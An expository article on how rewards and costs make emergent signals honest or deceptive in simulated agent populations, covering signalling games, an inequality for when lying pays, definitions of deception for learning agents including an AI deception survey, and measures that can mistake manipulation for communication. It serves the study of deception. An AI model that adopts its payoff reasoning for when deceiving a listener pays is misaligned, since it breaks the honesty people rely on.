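# How rewards and costs make emergent signals honest or deceptive in simulated populations

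## Signals, rewards and costs in a simulated population

Emergent signalling is the appearance of a working system of signals among agents that started without one. Researchers study it by simulating a population of simple agents, such as evolved robot controllers, neural networks or, lately, language models. They give one agent information that another could use, provide something to signal with, such as a symbol, a light or a dance, and let the agents' behaviour change over many rounds. Philosophers have used these simulations to ask how words could acquire meaning by convention, biologists to study alarm calls and begging, and machine-learning researchers to get artificial agents to coordinate. Nobody tells the agents what a signal means or that they should be truthful. The modeller decides what earns an agent a reward and what a signal costs, and those decisions largely determine whether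 the signals that emerge are informative, empty or misleading.

Most of these simulations have the same few parts. The hidden state is some fact about the simulated world, such as which of two patches holds food. A sender observes the state and emits a signal. A listener (many papers say "receiver") perceives the signal but not the state, and then chooses an act. The signal has no built-in meaning. In the studies that *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys, symbols have neither meanings nor rules of use when a run begins. The objective is whatever the simulation selects or trains for. In evolutionary models this is fitness, roughly the number of offspring an agent leaves, and in learning models it is reward.

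### Two states, two signals

The smallest case is the Lewis signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 as an account of how conventions of meaning arise. The state is A or B, with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends signal 1 or signal 2. The listener sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, one right for A and the other for B. Both agents earn 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise.

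A sender in this game has four possible rules: send 1 in A and 2 in B, do the reverse, always send 1, or always send 2. The listener also has four, since it can read the signals either way round or ignore them and always choose the same one of two acts. Of the sixteen pairings, two use the same code and always succeed, two use opposite codes and always fail, and twelve succeed half the time because at least one agent always does the same thing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that each agent gets 0.5 a round by guessing and 1 with a shared code, so communication gains each of them exactly 0.5 a round.

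A perfect pairing is called a signalling system, and Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, stresses that nothing in the game favours one such system over its mirror image. Accidents of a population's history determine which one it reaches. The population then stays there, because an agent that changes its rule alone earns strictly less. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, measures the information that signals carry in bits. Before any learning, signal 1 leaves the probability of A at one half. In the signalling system that pairs signal 1 with A, it raises that probability to 1. Since log₂(1/0.5) = 1, each signal carries one bit, just enough to identify the state.

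The game also has pooling equilibria, stable states in which senders behave the same way whatever they have observed, so their signals carry no information. The sender gains nothing by using signals well if the listener ignores them, and the listener gains nothing by paying attention if the sender emits the same signal in A and in B, so neither can do better by changing its behavior alone.

### How behaviour changes

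Evolutionary simulations work on a population of agents with inherited rules. Agents whose rules earn more leave more copies of themselves (selection), and now and then a copy differs from its parent (mutation). The standard formula for selection is the replicator dynamics:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [W(Sᵢ) − W(S)]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses rule i, W(Sᵢ) is the average payoff of that rule, and W(S) is the average payoff of the whole population. A rule spreads when its payoff is above the population average. Suppose that by chance 60 per cent of listeners read signal 1 as A and signal 2 as B, while 40 per cent read them the other way round. A sender that uses the majority's code succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a sender that uses the reverse code only 40 per cent, so the majority's code spreads among senders. Listeners then also do better with that code, so it keeps spreading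 in both groups until everyone uses it.

Skyrms reports that with two equally likely states, selection carries almost every starting population to a signalling system. If one state is much more likely than the other, listeners can do well by always acting as if it holds. Senders then have no reason to signal, and a sizeable range of starting populations ends up in this outcome, called pooling. With three equally likely states, some populations settle on a code that doesn't distinguish between two of them. Mutation keeps every rule in the population at a low level, which can move a population out of pooling, depending on how unequal the probabilities of the two states are.

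In reinforcement learning, an individual agent changes its behaviour during its own lifetime, becoming more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Freeborn explains the process with urns. The sender has an urn of signal balls for each state, and the listener has an urn of act balls for each signal. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. If the state is A, the sender draws signal 1 and the listener draws the act that fits A, both receive a reward of 1. The sender then adds another signal-1 ball to its A urn, and the listener adds another ball for that act to its signal-1 urn. Each agent's chance of repeating its choice rises from one half to two thirds. The agents add no balls after a failed round.

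*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated population of neural-network agents. Two agents look at the same scene, and the speaker sends a single symbol to identify one object in it. Both earn 1 if the listener chooses the right object and 0 otherwise. The speaker then adjusts its network to reduce a loss of −log π × R, where π is the probability it gave to the symbol it sent and R is the reward. After a success, this makes the symbol more likely in similar scenes. After a failure, R is 0 and the speaker does not change, but the listener still learns because the simulation shows it the right object. Over many encounters, the population converges on shared conventions.

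Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, emphasise a practical difference between the two methods. Replicator dynamics selects among rules that the modeller listed beforehand, whereas a learning agent can arrive at rules nobody listed, within the limits of its memory and design. The difference matters less for questions about incentives. Skyrms notes that replicator dynamics is a limiting case of reinforcement learning, and under both methods behaviour moves towards whatever raises the objective.

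A common reward does not guarantee a single common code, though. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2022), agents learn whom to visit as well as how to signal. In 87 per cent of runs, a group appeared whose members send signals in one code and read signals in the other. Such an agent would fail every time with a copy of itself, and does well only because it has learnt to visit agents with the opposite combination.

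### Cheap talk

The signals in the examples so far are cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think such signals can still be useful because, although talk has no direct effect on payoffs, the listener's response does. If a misinformed listener's mistakes hurt the sender too, the sender has a reason to be accurate.

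Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. Rayco wants to give a demanding job to an able Sally and an undemanding job to a less able one. Suppose that a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 1 from the undemanding job and 0 from the demanding one, which would only cause her stress. She has no reason to exaggerate, and Rayco can take her word. Now let the demanding job pay better, so that she gets 2 from it even if her ability is low. She will claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the intermediate case, in which interests agree only in part, in 1982.)

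Garrido-Merchán points out that when no reward term depends on the message, a sender in training can learn only from how the listener responds. If the listener ignores the channel, the sender has nothing to learn from. A run that ends with an unused channel has therefore converged on an equilibrium of the game.

### When a lie pays

Sally's two situations differ in what a false claim does to her own payoff. One inequality can hold that quantity together with the others that matter. It describes a single encounter with a listener of fixed habits, which is a considerable simplification. A lie here is just a signal that, in the code the listener uses, stands for a state that does not obtain; what ought to count as deception is a harder matter. Sending the false signal in place of the honest one pays when

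q(g − wh) > Δc + L

| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| g | the sender's gain if the listener believes the lie | the task |
| h | the listener's loss if it believes the lie | the task |
| w | the weight of the listener's payoff in the sender's objective | the modeller, through kinship or shared reward |
| Δc | the extra cost of the false signal over the honest one | the modeller |
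| L | the lying penalty, a charge on falsehood itself | the modeller |
| q | the probability that the listener believes the signal, that is, acts on it | the listeners' evolution or learning |

The left side is the sender's expected gain from lying. With probability q the listener acts on the signal, which raises the sender's own payoff by g and lowers the listener's by h, a loss that the sender's objective counts at weight w. With probability 1 − q the listener ignores the signal, and the outcome is the same whichever signal the sender chose. The right side is the cost of the lie, which the sender incurs whether or not the listener believes it.

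If a forager that has found food sends the signal for "nothing here" and a rival believes it, the forager eats 3 units more (g = 3) and the rival eats 4 fewer (h = 4). When the forager gives the rival's payoff no weight (w = 0) and signals are free, the condition is 3q > 0, so lying is worthwhile whenever the rival might believe the signal. Raising w shrinks the bracketed term, g − wh. At w = 0.5 it is 3 − 2 = 1, and lying is still worthwhile. At w = 0.75 it is zero, and above 0.75 it is negative, so lying is not worthwhile however likely the rival is to believe the signal.

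When w is 0 again and the false signal costs 1 more than the honest one, the condition becomes 3q > 1, so lying is advantageous only if q is above one third. Adding a lying penalty of 1 raises the threshold to two thirds. Weak measures can also add up. With w = 0.5 and Δc = 1, the condition is q > 1, which is impossible, although neither measure alone would stop a lie to a fully trusting listener.

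The earlier examples fit the same scheme. In the Lewis game, a lie that the listener believes lowers the sender's payoff by 1, so g is −1 and the sender never gains by lying. For a low-ability Sally, g is also −1 when the demanding job would only cause her stress. When that job pays better, g is 1 and Rayco's loss h is 3, so honesty is the better policy for her only if she gives Rayco's payoff a weight of at least one third.

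### What the modeller sets and what emerges

A modeller can write w directly into the objective. For simulated relatives, w is the coefficient of relatedness, r. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, whose agents play a game in which one animal asks another for a resource, use the objective Fᵢ = Pᵢ + rPⱼ, the agent's own payoff plus r times its partner's. In learning models, a team reward has the same effect. If the objective is the sum of both payoffs, w is 1, and a lie benefits an agent only when it raises that sum by more than the lie costs. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the agents in the representative studies they describe share their reward completely. Those studies show that codes can emerge, but they are poor evidence on honesty because their agents had no conflict of interest.

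Costs need more care than the inequality suggests, because a cost of signalling is not necessarily a cost of lying. Skyrms works through several cases with the two-state game. In the first, signal 1 has a cost and signal 2 is free, whatever the state. If the states are equally likely, a sender using either signalling system incurs the cost half the time. If its average cost exceeds 0.5, the total gain from communication, the signalling systems disappear. Smaller costs can also do harm. If state A has a probability of one third, signal 1 costs 0.3 and the listener incurs a cost of 0.1 for attending to signals, pooling becomes strictly stable, and any agent that tries to communicate on its own does worse.

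Skyrms then makes the cost of a signal depend on the state. Signal 1 costs nothing in A and 0.3 in B, while signal 2 costs 0.3 in A and nothing in B. Pooling is no longer an equilibrium, since a sender reduces its costs by matching signal to state even when nobody listens. But a population can still settle on the reverse code, with signal 2 for A and signal 1 for B, in which senders incur the 0.3 cost every time and listeners understand them perfectly. All of those signals are wrong if the modeller's costs define the correct signal for each state. Anyone who adds a lying penalty L to a simulation has the same problem, because the penalty needs a definition of falsehood, which may differ from the agents' own convention.

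The task usually determines the values of g and h. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) gives the example of foraging robots that Dario Floreano and colleagues evolved. Only a limited number of robots fit around the food, so a robot that signals the food's location risks losing its place to a competitor. This cost results from the size of the food source, and the researchers did not set it directly.

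Zubek and colleagues write that "what is included explicitly in the cost function is a nontrivial question", and the models they review differ in what they include. The basic signalling game rewards successful communication directly and gives both sides the same reward. Floreano's robots earned fitness from foraging alone, so signalling mattered only through its effect on which robots fed. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel penalised their agents for enlarging the vocabulary, which built part of the language's form into the objective. Paul Grouchy and colleagues set no explicit objective and let two robots reproduce whenever they met. Zubek and colleagues favour that last approach because it leaves the agents more room to evolve something the modeller did not expect. Its drawback for studying honesty is that the modeller can no longer read g and h off the reward function and has to estimate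 them from the runs.

In most evolving or learning populations, nobody sets the remaining quantity, q. Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, separates parameters the experimenter sets from traits that evolve in a simulation of bee-like foragers. The experimenter chooses parameters such as how much food there is and how widely it is scattered. The colonies' heritable traits include receiver attention, the probability that a worker follows another's dance instead of searching at random. Communication by dancing evolves when food is moderately hard to find, but not when food is so abundant that workers find it unaided or so sparse that dancers have little to report. Selection in this model acts on whole colonies, so a dancer has nothing to gain by misleading its nestmates, and attention responds only to how useful the dances are. Where senders do gain by lying,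 listeners that can adapt have a further reason to stop acting on the signal. In the forager example with Δc = 1, lying stops benefiting the sender once q has fallen to one third.

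## What counts as a deceptive signal

The inequality for lying counted every signal that is false in the listener's code as a lie. That is too broad for scoring a simulation, because a forager with a faulty sensor also sends false signals but isn't deceiving anyone. On the traditional philosophical account, a person who deceives intends to cause a false belief. But the sender in a simulation may be a controller with thirty connection weights and no intentions, and its listener may have no beliefs. Researchers therefore need a definition that they can apply to a record of states, signals, acts and payoffs.

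### Definitions without intentions

Biologists had the same difficulty with fireflies and butterflies, so they defined deception by the sender's benefit instead of its intention. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) say that deception occurs when a listener registers a signal Y and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. Suppose Y is an alarm call that senders usually give when a predator is near, and listeners flee when they hear it. A caller that has seen no predator deceives a rival if it scares the rival away from food and eats the food itself. If the caller mistook a falling branch for a hawk and gained nothing, Searcy and Nowicki would call it an error. Deception in this sense is usually called functional deception, because the behaviour has the effects of deception whatever goes on in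 the animal's head.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms expressed the idea in terms of signalling games in his 2010 book *Signals*. According to Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, he defines a signal as carrying misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. Misinformation is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". These probabilities need not be anyone's beliefs, since an experimenter can calculate them by counting how often each state accompanied each signal.

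Skyrms measures gain and loss against what the sender and listener would earn if the listener knew the true state. The sender benefits if it earns more than it would in that case, and the listener loses if it earns less.

### A signal that is usually false and still worth following

Suppose a spot has food with probability 0.2. A sender that can see the spot signals 90 per cent of the time when there is food and 30 per cent of the time when there isn't. In 100 rounds, that makes 18 true signals and 24 false ones, so 57 per cent of the signals are false. Yet hearing a signal raises the probability of food from 0.2 to 18/42, or about 0.43, and silence lowers it to 2/58, or about 0.03.

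The standard measure of how much the signals reveal is mutual information:

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

Here s is a state and m is a signal, with silence counted as a signal, and the sum runs over all pairs of s and m. The result is 0 if the signals carry no information about the state. The maximum here is 0.72 bits. This is less than the one bit of the two-state Lewis game because a listener that always guesses "no food" is already right four times in five. The sender's signals carry 0.18 bits.

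A listener that walks to the spot earns 3 if it finds food and loses 1 if it does not, while staying put earns it 0. Without a signal, the expected payoff of walking is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the listener stays. After a signal, the expected payoff is about 0.71, so the listener goes. The sender earns 1 every time the listener leaves, because it then has the patch they shared to itself.

Each of the 24 false signals fits the functional definition. It lowers the probability of the true state, "no food", from 0.8 to 0.57, the sender gains 1 that it would not have received from a fully informed listener, and the listener loses 1. Over all 100 rounds, however, the listener earns 18 × 3 − 24 = 30 by following the signals and nothing by ignoring them. Searcy and Nowicki call such a signal "honest on average", meaning that a listener does better by using it than by ignoring it. A signal can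 therefore be honest on average and deceptive in more than half of its uses, because deception is judged for each use in a particular state and average honesty is judged over all uses. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable in this average sense, which still allows frequent deception.

### Objections to the functional definition

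Skyrms's test has a flaw that the food example doesn't reveal because it has only two states. With two states, anything that raises the probability of the false one must lower that of the true one, but with three, a signal can raise both. Fallis and Lewis imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from one third to one half. One of those two is also empty, so the probability of a false state has risen. By Skyrms's test you have received misinformation, although you have only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads only if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. Specialists disagree about the best measure of accuracy, but under every measure they have proposed, seeing the empty cup is not misleading.

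The correction changes whether Skyrms's main example counts as deceptive. The example has three equally likely states. In states 1 and 2, the listener earns 10 from the act that fits the state and 8 from a compromise act, while the sender earns 2 from the fitting act and 10 from the compromise. In state 3, both do best with the same act. The sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3, so the listener cannot tell state 1 from state 2 and chooses the compromise. Skyrms regards every use of the shared signal as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis reply that the signal truthfully rules out state 3, just as lifting a cup rules out that cup, and that the sender only withholds the rest.

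They do find deception in a variant where the sender uses signal 1 in seven ninths of state-1 cases and two ninths of state-2 cases, and signal 2 in the rest. When the sender uses signal 1 in state 2, it lowers the probability of the true state from one third to two ninths. But the listener responds to both signals with the compromise act, so both agents earn the same as when the sender only withheld information. A test based only on probabilities can therefore classify a signal as deceptive even when the false signal doesn't change what anyone does.

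The corrected test also has trouble with mimicry. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. Once this mimicry is established, the flash rules out "no female nearby" but does not change the odds of a mate versus a predator. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash then no longer misleads, but concede that it seems deceptive. Their paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a different account of what signals mean, under which the flash does deceive the male.

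Skyrms's way of measuring the sender's gain can also count a misleading signal as beneficial when selection makes it rarer. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender in one state gets a payoff of 0 if it reveals that state, 4 if it sends a misleading signal and 12 if it sends an uninformative one. Skyrms compares the misleading signal only with revealing the state, so the sender appears to gain 4. But the sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5, so the misleading signal becomes rarer under the replicator dynamics and looks more like an accident than a strategy. Researchers can avoid this problem fairly easily in a simulation by comparing the misleading signal with every other signal the sender could have sent in that state, including silence, and checking whether selection or learning makes it more frequent.

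Fallis and Lewis would drop the requirement that a deceptive signal leave the listener worse off, because it excludes white lies and does not help explain why a sender keeps sending the signal. Searcy and Nowicki's definition does not include it either. The requirement is still worth keeping for populations with conflicting interests, because a listener that loses nothing by believing a false signal has no incentive to stop believing it.

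In his 2011 review of Skyrms's book, Peter Godfrey-Smith started from that incentive. Some uses of a signal help to keep the listener responding, while others would end the response if they became common enough, and he identifies deception with the second kind. The idea works well in the food example, where the walk is worthwhile as long as the probability of food after a signal is above one quarter. More true signals never push the probability below that level, but false ones do once the sender signals in over 67.5 per cent of the cases without food. In the three-state variant, however, the sender could send signal 1 in every state-2 case and the listener would still choose the compromise. Signal 2 makes the listener better informed when sent in state 2, yet the listener would change its response to signal 2 if the sender used it there more than eight times in nine. Fallis and Lewis conclude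 that undermining the response is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception.

Gregory McWhirter defines deception by comparing an individual sender with its population. A sender misuses a signal if it departs from average usage in a way that makes listeners, who know only the average, underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of a false one. This definition suits a population with only a few senders who lie, but it gives an odd result when they all do. If every sender in the food example lies at the same 30 per cent rate, none departs from the average, so none misuses the signal.

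### Definitions that require intention

Some researchers have tried to keep intention in the definition of deception and make it measurable. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed such a definition for causal games, which are diagrams of what each agent observes and what each decision affects. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent does not believe. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true. It intends an effect of its action if some other action would have served it at least as well had the effect been going to happen anyway.

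In the food example, an experimenter would fix the listener so that it always treats the spot as having food, then check whether the sender still has a use for its signal. It doesn't, so it was signalling to influence the listener. The test excludes falsehoods that are side effects, such as a light that comes on whenever a robot turns. The test is harder to apply to very simple agents, because a fixed controller cannot adjust its behaviour when the experimenter changes the situation. To find out what the agent would have done, the experimenter has to run the evolution or training again under the changed conditions.

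*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of deception by AI systems, uses a functional definition to avoid presupposing mental states. It distinguishes strategic falsehood from error by three observable marks: the signal becomes more likely as its payoff to the sender rises, it recurs in similar conditions, and intervening on it changes what the listener believes and does. These marks largely replace intention as the test. The survey's formal definition is less successful at avoiding mental states, because it compares the listener's belief with the sender's belief instead of with the world. In a simple simulation, the state the sender observed can stand in for its belief. Helpfully, a forager that faithfully reports a broken sensor's reading then counts as mistaken, not deceptive.

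### Four outcomes

In honest signalling between simulated agents, signals move the listener towards the true state, and both agents earn more than they would without signals. In false signalling, they move the listener towards a false state, and the sender gains while the listener loses. The food channel contains both, so reporting its rate of false signalling makes more sense than labelling the whole channel honest or dishonest.

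A sender suppresses information by staying silent or by sending signals that it uses equally often in every state, so the listener learns nothing. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) simulated a negotiation game in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, and an agent that did well without communication learnt to hide its offers. Researchers disagree about whether silence can deceive. The biologist Marc Hauser counts it as functional deception if an animal benefits by failing to signal in a context where signalling is normal. Searcy and Nowicki are doubtful. They describe an animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat. Its neighbours would like to hear about smaller finds too, but its silence breaks no convention.

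Silence is neutral, however, only if listeners infer nothing from it. In the food example, they have learnt that silence usually means an empty spot. In two rounds out of 100, the sender is silent although there is food, and listeners lower their estimate of the probability of food from 0.2 to 0.03. This silence is misinformation by the functional test. It is an error because the sender gains nothing from it, but it would be deceptive if the sender gained by keeping the food for itself.

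In the remaining outcome, the roles are reversed, and a listener uses information from a sender against the sender's interest. Searcy and Nowicki mention the chemicals in human sweat that may attract disease-carrying mosquitoes. Sweat is a cue, a by-product of something else, because it did not evolve to inform anyone. Listeners can also exploit senders through a channel built for messages. In some of Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs, the listener learned so much from the messages that the sender did worse than it would have done with no communication. This can happen even if every message is accurate.

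### What the measures detect

Five versions of the food channel show that some common measures reveal little about which outcome a simulation has reached. In the first four rows of the table, the listener goes to the spot when it hears the signal and otherwise stays put. Gains are averages per round, compared with having no channel.

| Sender's behaviour | Mutual information | Influence on the listener | Listener's gain | Sender's gain |
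|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals only if there is food | 0.72 bits | full | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Signals in 90% of food cases and 30% of others | 0.18 bits | full | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Signals only if there is no food, to a listener that has not adjusted | 0.72 bits | full | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| Gives off the 90%/30% signal as a by-product, and loses 1 whenever the listener finds food | 0.18 bits | full | +0.30 | −0.18 |
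| Signals equally often in both states, to a listener that ignores it | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information between signals and states measures how closely the two are correlated, so it is the same for a sender that never lies and one that perfectly inverts the code, making every signal false. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008), a draft of the later book, points out that in the Lewis game, signals can carry as much information as possible about both the state and the receiver's coming act even when the receiver gets the act wrong every time. Mutual information between states and signals also doesn't show whether receivers respond to the signals.

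In 2019, Ryan Lowe and colleagues used a measure called the causal influence of communication to test whether messages affect what a listener does. The experimenter replaces one message with another, keeps everything else the same, and records how much the listener's choice changes. Garrido-Merchán treats this dependence of choices on messages, called "positive listening", as half the evidence that a code has emerged. The other half is "positive signalling", meaning that messages depend on what the sender privately knows.

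Passing both tests is still compatible with exploitation, since a liar needs an attentive listener as much as an honest sender does. Influence is at its maximum in four rows of the table, and only one of them describes plain honesty. Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that researchers who use influence to choose among trained models may end up choosing manipulation. (Some researchers go further and pay agents a bonus for influence.)

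Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the two measures look good but the listener gains nothing. A judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half, and 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. After such a report the probability of guilt is one half, so the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants. Without the investigation, the judge would convict no one. The reports carry about 0.28 bits of information and determine every verdict. But if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge is no better off, because 70 per cent of verdicts are correct with or without the investigation.

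The measurement must therefore include payoffs, and researchers usually account for them by comparing the simulation with one in which the channel is silent. A population that never had a channel is a fairer baseline than one whose channel is cut after training, because a listener that has learnt to read silence as "no food" will go on doing so when the experimenter imposes the silence. Agents that can see each other move may also coordinate without signals, so a gain in reward does not prove that the signals caused it. Noukhovitch and colleagues excluded that possibility in their main game by giving the sender no other way to affect the listener.

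It also matters whose payoff the researcher compares. The by-product row has a combined gain of 0.12 a round, which would count as successful communication if the researcher looked only at the total. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore require both agents to do better than they would without communication. This test rejects the inverted code and the by-product, which measures of information and influence could not do. But it accepts the 90/30 channel, where most signals are false, so a researcher interested in lying still has to count the false signals.

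Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* for judging the whole channel rather than individual signals. Martínez returns to Skyrms's three-state game and looks at the efficient channels, those in which neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. In the channel midway between the sender's favourite and the listener's favourite, each gives up half of what is at stake between them. One signal in that channel, sent in state 2, still lowers the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30, and the sender benefits, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by Fallis and Lewis's. Calling this exploitation seems wrong. But evolution and learning also adjust individual uses of a signal, so a sender can still have an incentive to lie a little more often even when the channel is fair on average.

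A sender and a listener can both earn full reward without sharing an understanding of what their signals mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put the sender and the listener of a Lewis game in separate environments, so that they had only the signal and the reward in common. Some pairs learned to coordinate perfectly even though the sender would have chosen a different act from the listener if it had received the same signal. These agents then failed to coordinate successfully with new partners. Populations of at least three agents, all of which interacted with one another, avoided the problem. To count false signals, an experimenter therefore has to define each signal's meaning by how listeners respond to it, because the sender may interpret it differently.

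## How closely the sender's and the listener's rewards agree

Sally, the job applicant, either had no reason to exaggerate or always claimed high ability. In many tasks the conflict is milder because the sender and the listener want nearly the same thing, but the sender would like the listener to go a little further than is best for the listener. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this situation. The model uses a single number to express reward alignment, meaning how far an outcome that is better for the sender is also better for the listener. Researchers still compare learning agents with the model's predictions.

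Suppose a sender has seen how much food a patch holds, a quantity θ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The listener receives a signal and decides how long to forage there, y, on the same scale. The listener's loss is (y − θ)², so it does best when y = θ. The sender does best when y exceeds θ by a fixed amount b, called the sender's bias, so its loss is (y − θ − b)². Signals are cheap talk, meaning they affect these losses only through the listener's choice of y. The two agents agree completely when b = 0, and they agree less as b grows.

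### Why exact reports fail and rough ones last

Suppose b is 0.05 and the sender reports θ exactly to a listener that believes it. A sender that has seen θ = 0.4 wants the listener to choose 0.45, so it gains by reporting 0.45. Senders in nearly every other state can gain in the same way. Once the listener notices, it subtracts 0.05 from each report, and the sender then has to add 0.10 to get the choice it wants. Whatever the listener subtracts, the sender gains by adding 0.05 more than that. Exact reporting is therefore unstable at any b above zero.

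A rough signal can last because it gives the sender no way to exaggerate slightly. If the sender can bring about only two responses, a lower one y₁ and a higher one y₂, it prefers whichever is nearer to θ + b. It therefore chooses y₁ when θ + b is below the midpoint between them and y₂ when θ + b is above it, which divides the states into two intervals. Any larger set of responses also divides the states into intervals, and a signal reveals only which interval θ is in.

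The lengths of the intervals follow from the switching points. Call the cuts a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1. A listener that knows only that θ lies between two cuts does best to choose the midpoint. A sender exactly at the cut aᵢ must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, so both must be equally far from its favourite response, aᵢ + b:

aᵢ + b − (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 − aᵢ − b

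This simplifies to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If two neighbouring intervals were equally long, a sender at the boundary between them would prefer the higher response. Lengthening the upper interval raises that response until the sender is indifferent between the two. Signals are therefore most precise about small amounts of food and vaguest about large amounts, where a sender that prefers to exaggerate is least believable.

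If the first interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Garrido-Merchán works this out for b = 0.05. Three intervals are possible because 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6, but four are not, because 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2. With three intervals, 3ℓ + 0.6 = 1, so the first has length 2/15. The second is 0.2 longer, which puts the cuts at 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.13 and 0.47. The listener responds to the three signals with 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A sender at the first cut would like 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30.

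The table gives the most informative stable code for several biases. The last column compares the listener's average loss with 1/12, the average loss without signals.

| Bias b | Intervals | Cuts | Share of the listener's loss that signals remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, closest together near 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
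| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, the signals stop carrying information. Suppose a low signal meant "no food at all", so the listener responded with 0, and a high signal meant any food, so it responded with 0.5. Even a sender that has seen an empty patch would like a response of 0.25, which is equally far from 0 and 0.5. If the bias is any larger, senders prefer the high signal in every state, and the listener learns nothing from it.

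The interval signals are all true, but the sender withholds information by making them vague, and the listener draws the right conclusion from what remains. Because the listener's response is correct on average, the sender doesn't get the extra b on average, and its expected loss is always the listener's plus b². So before it sees the state, the sender wants the listener to be as well informed as possible, and Crawford and Sobel prove that both agents prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. But the sender cannot commit itself to accurate signals. In each state it gains by exaggerating to a listener that trusts it, so a listener that knows this trusts it less.

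The theory leaves open which equilibrium a population will reach. At b = 0.05 the three-interval code is stable, but so are a two-interval code with its cut at 0.4 and pooling. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof that interval equilibria exist contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected. The theorem itself was right.)

### What shared reward does to the bias

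A modeller can reduce b by letting each agent's objective count the other's payoff at weight w. The sender's combined loss is then (y − θ − b)² + w(y − θ)², which is smallest at y = θ + b/(1 + w). The listener's is smallest at y = θ + wb/(1 + w). The distance between the two favourites is

b(1 − w)/(1 + w)

and this takes the place of b in all the formulas above. At w = 0.5 the bias falls to a third of its original value, so a sender with b = 0.05 can use five intervals instead of three. At w = 1 the bias is zero and exact reporting becomes stable.

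This works only if both agents have the shared objective. If only the sender has it, the listener's favourite response stays at θ and the bias shrinks to b/(1 + w). At w = 1 the bias is b/2, which allows four intervals. No finite weight in the sender's objective removes the conflict, whereas the forager's single all-or-nothing lie stopped being worthwhile above w = 0.75. The conflict remains because small exaggerations harm the listener so little that the sender's concern for it hardly discourages them. With b = 0.05, for example, exaggerating by 0.01 to a trusting listener raises the sender's own payoff by 0.0009 and lowers the listener's by only 0.0001.

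### Learning on a circle

Agents that start from random behaviour may not find any of these equilibria, and early results in deep learning were discouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), self-interested agents made no use of a cheap-talk channel, and Lazaridou and Baroni reported a similar failure in simulated social dilemmas. By 2020 many researchers believed that emergent communication required full cooperation, although this does not follow from the theory.

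Noukhovitch and colleagues tested that belief in 2021 with a game in which they could set the conflict of interest precisely. The sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the listener's target lies b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 64, 128 or 256. The listener sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At b = 0° the agents' interests coincide. At b = 180° the targets are opposite each other and the two losses always add up to 180°, so one agent can do better only if the other does worse. A listener that learns nothing from the symbol can only guess, which gives each agent an average loss of 90°.

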